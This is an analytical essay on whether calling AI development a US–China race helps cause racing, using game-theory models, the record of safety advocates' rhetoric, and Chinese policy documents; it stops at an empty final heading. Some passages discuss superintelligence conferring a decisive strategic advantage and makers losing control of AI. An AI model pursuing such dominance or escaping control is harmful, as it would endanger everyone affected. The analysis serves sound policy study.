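# Does calling AI development a race help to cause one? The argument, and the case against safety advocates who use race language

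## What is the AI race, and who says there is one?

"The AI race" is the common name for the competition to be first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. In American politics, the phrase nearly always refers to competition with China. When a reporter asked Donald Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he said that the United States was leading and that he wanted it to stay in front "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

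Some researchers worry that constant talk of an AI race will lead governments and companies to start racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) set out an early version of this concern, which has since gained some well-placed supporters. Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge anthology from the Bennett School of Public Policy, include the war historian Lawrence Freedman and a former Japanese foreign minister, Kono Taro. The collection's central warning is that the arms-race framing can make itself true, and that this matters more than whether the framing is accurate.

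### Race talk and racing

An AI race is a situation in which developers or states speed up mainly because they fear a rival will get there first. The race narrative is the public description of AI development as a contest that one side must win, and people can repeat it whether or not such a contest exists.

The second definition depends on motive rather than speed. A country that invests in AI because its workforce is ageing is not racing, however much it spends, and neither is a company that builds better models because customers pay for them. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use nearly the same test in *Against racing to AGI*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.) On their account, a racer's main motive is to reach AGI before others do, so it avoids any rule or promise that would slow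 its own work and tries to slow its competitors.

The American record is mixed by those signs. Washington has used export controls to limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which looks like an attempt to slow a competitor. But it has repeatedly loosened those controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the loosening as a hint that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. They call it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing at all, partly because they do not see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

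Motives are hard to observe from outside, which is a problem for every side of this argument. A government that is racing and one that is only investing heavily could look alike for years. Trump's remark is an example of the race narrative, but it is also some evidence of a race, because he gives fear of losing a lead to China as his reason for not slowing down, and that is the motive in the definition.

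### Three contests under one name

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for at least three rivalries.

Companies compete to build frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The main contestants are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. They compete for researchers, customers and compute, the specialised chips and processing power used to train and run AI models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) bluntly states the sceptical view that the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the US. There are good reasons to take this view. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said in September 2026 that development should slow, Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, noted how hard it was to imagine companies holding back without being sure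 that competitors would do the same. If that is how the companies reason, they are in a race on the strict definition, and would be even if China had no AI industry.

The United States and China compete over civilian technology, but even people who agree that there is an AI race disagree about what would count as winning it. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes two incompatible answers. Senior officials under President Biden became increasingly concerned with AGI, and policy came to rely on chips as the chokepoint that would keep China from reaching it first. David Sacks, who was Trump's White House adviser on AI, said that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which makes the race a contest for market share. Two officials who both say "we must win the AI race"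 can therefore want opposite policies on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies, because a sale is a loss on the Biden-era view and may be a gain on Sacks's.

Armed forces compete too, over targeting, surveillance, autonomous weapons and the speed of command. Most of this competition involves narrow AI, systems that do one kind of task, and it would continue even if nobody believed in AGI. It is uncertain how much being first helps. Horowitz (2018) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that if private companies drive the technology, military applications may spread quickly and the innovator's advantage will be brief. But if commercial AI turns out to be hard to adapt for war, the leading powers may gain more from moving early, and those who fail to adapt may lose more. CNAS (2019), a Washington defence think tank, promoted an article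 warning that the perception of a race was the greater danger, because it could push every country to rush to deploy unsafe systems.

The three contests overlap because the same chips and sometimes the same models serve all of them, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. A rising Pentagon budget for AI does not show that Beijing is trying to build AGI, and fierce competition between OpenAI and Anthropic does not show that the US government is racing anybody. Writers on both sides often switch from one contest to another without saying so.

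### Why getting there first is supposed to matter

In ordinary commerce, a company can survive coming second, as the second-best phone maker does when it earns less and tries again next year. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that there is no GDP race, since economic growth has no finish line. AGI would be different only if reaching it first had an effect that the losers could not undo.

In the usual account, AGI could do the work of AI researchers, so each generation of systems would help build a better one faster than people could. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion. The outcome would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whoever controlled it could pull far ahead in science and industry, then turn that lead into military superiority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point a decisive strategic advantage,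 a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If every step in this account is right, a short lead at the right moment could lead to permanent dominance.

The early steps look less speculative than they once did. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years ago and now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. Anthropic put its own share at 80 per cent in June 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, and its model Claude was also proposing research directions. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half already gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

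The later steps, from a technological lead to domination, draw the most doubt. New inventions still have to pass through procurement and production, and spies may steal the advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state could protect its arsenal with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains disagreement over whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that losing the race is much less frightening if the winner does not gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the losers can jointly resist the winner and may catch up in time.

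Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the case for racing to four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Controlling it before competitors do gives a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is already racing, or probably will.

The race narrative supplies the last of the four, the belief that a rival is trying. A government could accept the other three and still feel no need to hurry if it believed that no rival was trying. The dispute about words therefore matters in practice, because a false belief about the rival is enough to make a government decide to speed up.

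### From 2017 to 2026

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council issued its AI plan, which Americans soon read in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). On 1 September, at the start of the school year, Russia's president made the claim reported in Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published their warning in February 2018. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed sweeping chip export controls on China. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a pause in training the largest models. In 2024 a US congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in July 2025 the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should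 have the option to slow or pause. On 12 September Amodei asked for an immediate slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump refused because he sees AI leadership as central to the competition with China, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

### Safety advocates, and the charge against them

Many of the most prominent promoters of the race narrative have no special connection with AI safety. Transformer cites Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that America must win "the AI War". It also cites Mark Zuckerberg, who was questioned by the Senate in 2018 about a privacy scandal at his company and warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

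The more uncomfortable accusation concerns safety advocates, meaning people and organisations whose stated aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The word "stated" matters. The label takes the aim at face value and leaves open whether the work serves it. It also covers bodies that disagree about nearly everything except the danger:

- The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a halt.
- Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI study how states might manage the technology. Others with wider remits, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and RAND, have taken money from funders concerned with catastrophic risk.
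- Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the best known of those funders. It supported both of those institutes and once gave OpenAI $30 million.
- Anthropic, which researchers founded after leaving OpenAI in alarm at its pace, builds frontier models itself.

OpenAI is a borderline case because its founding mission was to build safe and beneficial AI but, according to Transformer, it has long promoted the idea of an AI race to policymakers in Washington.

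Because safety advocates are such a varied group, the claim that they spread the race narrative cannot be simply true or false. After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to take the power to stop unsafe models. A campaigner for a worldwide halt could welcome the second request but be uncomfortable with the first.

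Other safety advocates have talked of a race in order to prevent one. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) reported on a workshop about how to avoid a "winner-takes-all race for AGI". An undated page from the Future of Life Institute warned of the dangers of an AI race and, in the same passage, described companies in China as vying to catch up with the West and perhaps beat it. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, went further, stating as fact that the United States, China and other great powers were already in a dangerous race for new technologies. None of these texts urges anyone to win, but a reader in a defence ministry might take away only the idea of a race and not the warning.

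The critics are insiders too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to write the 2017 workshop report, the 2018 paper and the research behind the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on his work for their account of who promotes the narrative. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation its article lists among those that appear to have shaped Biden's policy. This is therefore largely a dispute within one community, and there are fewer independent sources than publications.

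Their case rests on two claims. The first is that talk of an AI race helps to cause racing, by leading companies or governments to speed up or refuse restraint more than they otherwise would. The second is that safety advocates have contributed to that talk and so share responsibility for the racing. The second claim is much weaker if the first is false. But even if the first is true, safety advocates could bear little of the blame if Wang, Zuckerberg and two presidents would have said the same things without them.

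## How could calling AI a race help to bring one about?

In a 2018 paper that shared the top prize at a conference on AI and ethics, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of three sets of dangers. The first comes from the race narrative alone, even if nobody is racing. People who hear that losing would be disastrous have little patience for slow, inclusive discussion of what AI is for, and they may start a race themselves. The second comes from an actual race, whoever wins it, because developers cut corners on safety and governance and the risk of conflict rises. The third comes from somebody winning, because whichever group controlled the technology would then hold the power. They thought that AI researchers had a role in responding to these dangers, and they looked for ways to describe AI development that might encourage collaboration instead.

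Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy: companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. They worried that talk of a race could intensify this existing rivalry.

A belief that makes itself true is usually called a self-fulfilling prophecy. The sociologist Robert Merton defined the term in a 1948 essay as a false picture of a situation that leads people to act in a new way, which makes the picture come true. In his example, depositors hear a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money and it fails. A rumour about a bank that was already insolvent would not qualify, because it was true from the start.

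For AI, the first condition depends on what Chinese leaders and companies were doing when Americans began to say that they were racing, which is a matter of historical evidence. The second condition is about cause and effect. The phrase "self-fulfilling" tends to obscure a weaker version of the thesis, that race talk could turn a mild rivalry into a fierce one without ever having been false, just as a rumour can hasten the collapse of a bank that was already in trouble. That would not meet Merton's definition, but it would be enough for the critics' case.

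Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applied the idea to American AI companies. She noticed that over about two years their public statements had shifted from the benefits of AI for all humanity to the harm that would follow if China got there first. The companies were addressing officials in Washington, but Chinese leaders could hear them too. Werner argued that if those leaders came to believe that falling behind meant permanent subjugation, they could logically respond either by trying to catch up or by trying to stop everyone, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips in Taiwan. Frightening enough claims about AI might therefore lead to a war rather than a race.

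Werner's evidence that China was already reacting is suggestive, but it does not separate the effect of words from the effect of policy. She notes that China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in chipmaking, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry. She presents both as retaliation for American trade measures, especially export controls, and the fund was the third of its kind in a decade. Chinese officials clearly respond to US government actions, but it is harder to tell from this record whether they also respond to statements by American executives.

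### From words to racing

Race language can most directly help cause a race by changing what each government believes the other intends. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now, but think it may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. An official in Beijing who reads an American action plan called "Winning the Race" has to decide whether the title is a slogan for voters or a statement of intent. Wrongly treating it as a slogan looks like the more dangerous mistake, so the official recommends more spending. American analysts then cite that spending as proof that China was racing all along. Werner calls this a feedback loop, in which each government's reaction justifies the other's alarm.

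Something similar can happen without any rhetoric, through a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) takes the idea from a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis and notes that the problem is worst when outsiders cannot tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. AI is a bad case because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count it as they count planes or missiles, tests of what it can do are imprecise, and the same systems can strengthen a country's cyber defences or undermine an adversary's. American officials may see chip controls as a way to protect a lead, while Chinese officials see them as an attempt to keep their country permanently behind.

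One objection to blaming the race narrative is that data centres and export rules might make two governments fear each other anyway, in which case changing the vocabulary would achieve little. The reply is that such actions are ambiguous, and people need some story to interpret them. A new data centre could be a commercial investment or part of a drive for AGI, and an official who has heard for years that the other country is in a race will tend to assume the second.

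Calling AI a race could also help to cause one through politics within a single country. Werner says that presenting AI as an existential contest with China is "essentially the only effective contemporary strategy" for winning support from both American parties for government funding. Her example is a Washington Post article in which OpenAI's Sam Altman called for huge public and private investment in AI infrastructure and used "we" in a way that blurred the line between his company and the country. She calls the technique securitisation, a term from international relations for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience will accept extraordinary measures. The technique works only if the audience accepts those measures. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition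 exaggerated foreign threats.

Calling AI a race can have an effect even if no Chinese official hears it. If Congress pays for more computing capacity because it fears China, American development speeds up, and the companies that receive the money gain a reason to keep encouraging that fear. Legislators who vote for the subsidy out of fear are racing in the strict sense, but the companies may not be, since they may only want the money.

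The same fear can discredit caution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for proposals by officials and companies to give up domestic rules for the sake of national security. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 hearing by saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". It also says the arms-race framing has reduced international agreements to toothless statements of principle. *Against the new space race*, an academic commentary, makes the same complaint about comparisons with the race to the Moon. People normally weigh a safety rule's benefits against its drawbacks. Once they accept that there is a race, they count any delay as a gain for the opponent, whatever harm the rule would have prevented.

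Companies that dislike regulation have other arguments against it, such as cost, and would presumably use those if they couldn't cite China. So a senator who cites China may be defending a position he holds for other reasons. It is unclear how many rules the China argument has stopped.

Finally, Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would promote secrecy and make it much harder for Chinese and American scientists to work together on safety. Scientists who meet regularly also learn something about what the other side is building and how worried it is. If their governments come to see such meetings as a source of leaks, each loses one of its better ways to find out that its fears are exaggerated. This part of the argument is plausible but rests mostly on general reasoning about rivalry.

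### A worked example with two countries

A simple model from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows when a change of belief is enough to start a race. Suppose two governments must each choose restraint or racing without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the government making the choice, and they are the same for both governments.

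| | Rival is restrained | Rival races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Choose restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Choose racing** | 3 | 2 |

The two governments do best if both hold back, which is worth 4 to each. If only one races, it gets 3, because the lead is valuable but hurrying is dangerous, and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 2. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to match the other's choice.

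Suppose one government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* > 2/3.

Suppose the government thinks there is a 0.75 chance that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 3 and racing 2.75, so the government holds back too. Then a public campaign claims that the rival is racing, and ministers lower their estimate to 0.6. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the government races. It does so even though nothing has changed in the rival country and ministers still think restraint there is more likely than not. Once the rival sees the government racing, its best choice is to race as well, since that gets it 2 instead of 0. Both countries end up with half of what they would have had if both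 had held back, and the claim that the rival is racing has become true.

This works like Merton's bank run, with governments in place of depositors. But the effect can be narrow. A campaign that cut the estimate from 0.95 to 0.7 would not change the decision. Neither would one that cut it from 0.6 to 0.3, because the government was already going to race. Talk about the rival's intentions matters when a government is near its threshold, and nobody outside the government knows where that threshold is.

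If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival is restrained, racing brings 5 and restraint 4. If the rival races, racing brings 2 and restraint 0. The government should therefore race whatever it believes about its rival, and so should the rival, although both would prefer mutual restraint to the mutual race that results. The story about the rival makes no difference here, because even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race to exploit it.

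Whether race talk causes racing depends on which game governments are playing. In an assurance game, each government prefers restraint if the others show it too, so a false rumour that a rival is racing can end mutual restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing whatever its rivals do, so they would race even without the rumour, and critics of the race narrative are objecting to a description of the race, not to its cause.

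The two games are closer than this suggests, though, because people also have to estimate the payoffs. Saying that one side *must win* makes a claim about the prize as well as the rival. Suppose ministers still put the chance of a restrained rival at 0.75 but come to believe that racing alone is worth 3.5 instead of 3. The threshold for restraint rises from 2/3 to 0.8, so they race. If they believed it was worth more than 4, they would race however much they trusted the rival. Someone who convinces a government that the winner takes everything can therefore start a race without saying anything false about China.

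### Enmity, numbers and information

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known formal model of an AI race. The model treats the participants' hostility as a variable. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses how cautious to be. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the best combination of high ability and low caution wins. The winner's level of caution then determines the chance that its AI causes a disaster, which harms every team equally.

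How much care a team takes depends on enmity, the model's term for how bad it would be for one team if another won safely. At zero enmity a team does not mind who wins, so it has no reason to take risks. At full enmity a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. In an invented example, a team can take every precaution and have a 50 per cent chance of winning, or cut corners and have a 90 per cent chance, but then one in five of its victories would end in disaster. Its rival is careful. If a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, a team at full enmity does better by cutting corners, which is worth 0.72 on average, than by being cautious, which is worth 0.5. If the same team instead values the rival's safe win at 0.8, caution is worth 0.9 and cutting corners 0.8, so it does better to be careful.

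Much race talk implies that the rival is an enemy. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance. Anyone who believes that should accept a considerable chance of disaster to prevent that outcome. Rendall and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

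Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can giving teams more information. According to *AI race*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, risks rise when teams go from knowing nothing about anyone's ability to knowing their own, or to knowing everybody's. A team that learns the race is close knows that a small cut in safety might win it. Reports that "China is only months behind" could therefore do harm even if they were accurate. This extends the argument beyond Merton's self-fulfilling prophecies, which must start out false.

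According to the same page, if people learn from the model that ignorance is safer, teams may become secretive, which makes it harder for them to trust each other. It would therefore be rash to conclude that nobody should publish comparisons of Chinese and American AI models. Abraham and colleagues also note that *Racing to the Precipice* does not explain why players invest in the contest at all. It shows how a race already under way becomes more or less reckless, so it is less useful for judging whether talk can start one.

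### Which game is it?

People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises their argument: if we do not build it, they will, and that would be worse, so we cannot stop even though we would like to. "They" may be another company or, more often, China. If this is correct, race talk is harmless because the dilemma exists whether or not anyone mentions it.

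Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out that argument as a table of payoffs and then reject it. They object, among other things, that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the opponent races regardless, so holding back would not stop them. If an American push towards AGI would change what China does, then China was not bound to race, and the game was not a prisoner's dilemma.

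In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenge the argument for racing while granting its assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. They argue that the prospect of such an advantage would give a rival strong reason to go to war before the system was finished. Its makers might also lose control of it, and even a successful project could undermine the democracy that built it. A government that cares about survival should fear these outcomes, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game. Their reasoning works best against people who make the largest claims for superintelligence. Someone who thinks of AI as a valuable but ordinary technology could dismiss both the military advantage and the dangers.

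The RAND report by Abraham and colleagues has "prisoner's dilemma" in its title, but its model allows for either game. In the model, two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

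A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline pace gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average from its better chance of being first, and loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and an assurance game (which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game) if *c* is larger. Suppose that coming first is worth 10 (*A*), coming second is worth 4 (*B*), and a slower country has a 30 per cent chance of being first (*x*). The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, so both countries race if *c* is 1, but mutual restraint is stable if *c* is 2.

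Their payoffs also imply a threshold of trust like the one in the worked example. A country does better to hold back when the probability that its rival will hold back exceeds the gain from accelerating divided by the harm, here 1.2 / 2, or 0.6. In both versions of the game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, because any acceleration imposes the full harm on everybody. Holding back would leave it in the same danger and also behind its rival. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification, meaning ways for each government to check what the other is doing. Verification would also be the natural remedy for a false rumour.

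In a longer version of their model, the two countries choose repeatedly, with some chance of AGI in every round, so each can punish the other for failing to cooperate. Cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because governments have more to gain from the steady returns before it arrives and more time to punish cheating. Where the prize outweighs the risk, believing that AGI is imminent therefore makes restraint harder, even if that belief has nothing to do with China.

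*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a richer model. It examines when a purely self-interested government would pause work on superintelligence. In the model, one country may be ahead of the other, and nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be far larger.

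The model has four cases. If the cost of catastrophe is high enough, both countries pause whether or not they trust each other. If it is low, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one form of this. If it is in between, they are in an assurance game, where both would pause if each could count on the other to do so. In the fourth case, one country is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. Pausing is still the leader's best choice even if it hears, accurately, that the laggard is racing. In this model, alarm about the rival's intentions can change a government's decision only in the assurance game.

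That middle zone runs from a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good to one about 8.9 times as bad, according to the formulas that Roussel and colleagues give. These figures assume evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly low uncertainty about the technology. A government that thinks human extinction is a real possibility might well judge the catastrophe to be worse than this whole range and pause regardless. One that thinks of loss of control as a serious industrial accident would be below the range and would race.

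These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the zone runs from about 0.8 to 5.9. A government that rates catastrophe exactly as bad as victory is good would then pause if its rival did, whereas in a winner-takes-all contest it would race whatever its rival did. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 15, the zone's lower edge in the winner-takes-all case would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. Nobody knows which risk is closer to the truth, so the model is more useful for showing what the disagreement is about than for settling it.

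Roussel and colleagues say the RAND model already bridges the two games, so the papers differ less than their titles suggest. They differ mainly over what happens to a country that pauses while its rival races. In RAND's version, the country gains nothing by pausing, because the rival's haste has already made AGI dangerous. In the 2026 version, the risk depends on who wins, so a careful country might still get there first and avert the catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues therefore find situations in which a lone pause makes sense, while Abraham and colleagues do not. Both papers have links to safety advocates, RAND's through funding from Open Philanthropy and the 2026 paper's through two of its seven authors, who have posts at the Future of Life Institute.

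In other models, the answer depends on more conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated populations of developers who imitate successful neighbours, and assumed that a disaster ruins only the developer who took the risk. When supremacy is close and careless teams work one and a half times as fast as careful ones, the paper's starting formulas show private and common interests conflicting only if carelessness carries a 33 to 78 per cent risk of disaster. Above that range developers choose safety by themselves, and below it speed is better for everyone. Unsafe behaviour also became much rarer when a few developers had many connections and most had few, which is closer to the real industry than a contest between equals. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026),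 a RAND paper, found that counting the cumulative risks of misuse and misalignment could make cooperation possible.

Cimpeanu and colleagues mention in passing that the promise of large rewards leads developers to neglect safety, and that this produces a racing narrative among them. Critics of race language put the narrative first and the racing second. If the incentives came first and the talk followed, racing and race talk would still appear together in the historical record, just as they would if the talk had caused the racing.

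People can hurry towards something that will hurt them, so the fact that AI companies say they are racing and are moving fast doesn't show that racing is good for them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for the person who does it, though she calls the companies' behaviour a fair response to her view. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, adds that rivals quickly copy advances in AI, so a country that races ahead often speeds up its competitors. If so, racing alone is worth less than the racers think, and they may be behaving as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma when they are really in an assurance game.

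This complicates the charge against safety advocates, because they have spread two ideas with opposing effects. They argue that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, which makes winning seem more valuable, but also that its makers could lose control of it, which makes trying to build it seem more dangerous. A defence minister who accepts both ideas may conclude that a treaty is worth pursuing, but one who accepts only the first has a reason to hurry.

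## Was China racing to build AGI when Americans said it was?

In Merton's example, the bank is sound when the rumour starts. The race narrative is a self-fulfilling prophecy in the same sense only if China was not racing when Americans began to say it was. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman was already warning American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asking for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official eventually decided that the warning was only a sales pitch.

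Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the narrative was false in *The most dangerous fiction*, which he wrote in 2025 and published as a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. He was disputing the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does accept that the two countries compete. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke call rivalry over AI inevitable for now.

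Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's evidence is mostly about China's priorities. They write that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods probably won't be enough to reach it. They see no sign of a Manhattan-type project, and China's leaders have not made AGI a national target. The leaders want AI to bring economic growth that does not depend on cheap exports. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* adds that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

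Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on the research behind the Transformer article, so agreement among these texts is weaker evidence than it seems. The underlying record is a better guide, provided that two claims are kept separate, since most of the evidence bears on only one of them. The first claim is that China is competing for economic adoption, which means getting its own factories, hospitals and offices to use AI widely and selling Chinese products abroad. The second is that China is racing to AGI because it fears the United States will get there first.

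### What Beijing planned

Americans had reason to read China's 2017 AI plan as a challenge, because it was openly competitive. The State Council set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists the plan's aim as using "first-mover advantage" to build a world power in science and technology.

It was a challenge over AI in general, though, not AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an April 2025 newsletter article, stages a debate between a "Believer" who thinks China is racing to AGI and a "Skeptic" who doubts it. The Skeptic points out that Beijing's priorities then were narrow uses such as facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation. Its much-promoted AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million on dozens of small research projects, and bore little resemblance to Altman's Manhattan Project.

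The AI+ initiative, which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI across industries, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. That comparison may understate official enthusiasm, since Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Even so, enthusiasm for robots and smart factories is evidence of competition over adoption.

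The five-year plan that China's legislature adopted in March 2026 is harder to dismiss because it includes a commitment to "explore development paths" for general AI. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document. But according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the cautious verb "explore" implies neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one route. A worried contributor to the LessWrong discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* noted that AGI got less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

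The same plan uses bolder language elsewhere. China promises "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). But the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that broad deployment still comes ahead of any exclusive focus on the frontier. If the government thought AGI would decide the century, it would presumably have promised extraordinary measures to build it, rather than giving it half a sentence.

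### A disputed translation

Much of the argument about Chinese intentions depends on how one phrase is translated, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but Transformer translates it more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses rather than a machine that outthinks people.

The difference mattered in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, used the phrase in a statement on AI development. ChinaTalk's Believer takes this as a shift towards serious AGI ambitions. The Skeptic replies that Chinese leaders usually let the party press explain what a big announcement means. A People's Daily article followed a couple of months later, and it contrasted "specialised" AI with AI that can do several tasks. Officials at the industry ministry do not seem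 to have had superintelligence in mind either when they used the same phrase for a funding priority. They listed it beside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects they described needed data centres with only 1,024 graphics chips.

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the modest translation of *tongyong rengong zhineng* no longer works, though Qian accepts it for 2017. The 2026 plan lists the term separately from "general-purpose large models", which would be redundant if both phrases meant a versatile tool.

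This seems right, and it weakens an argument sceptics often make. But it doesn't show that China was racing as Americans said, because many Chinese scientists who do mean AGI have a different idea of it. Qian describes a common view among them that human-level intelligence has to come from machines that act in the physical world and learn from the results. Robots gather that kind of experience slowly. Someone who expects AGI to arrive that way, rather than through a sudden intelligence explosion in software, has much less reason to fear losing by a few months.

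### Chips and money

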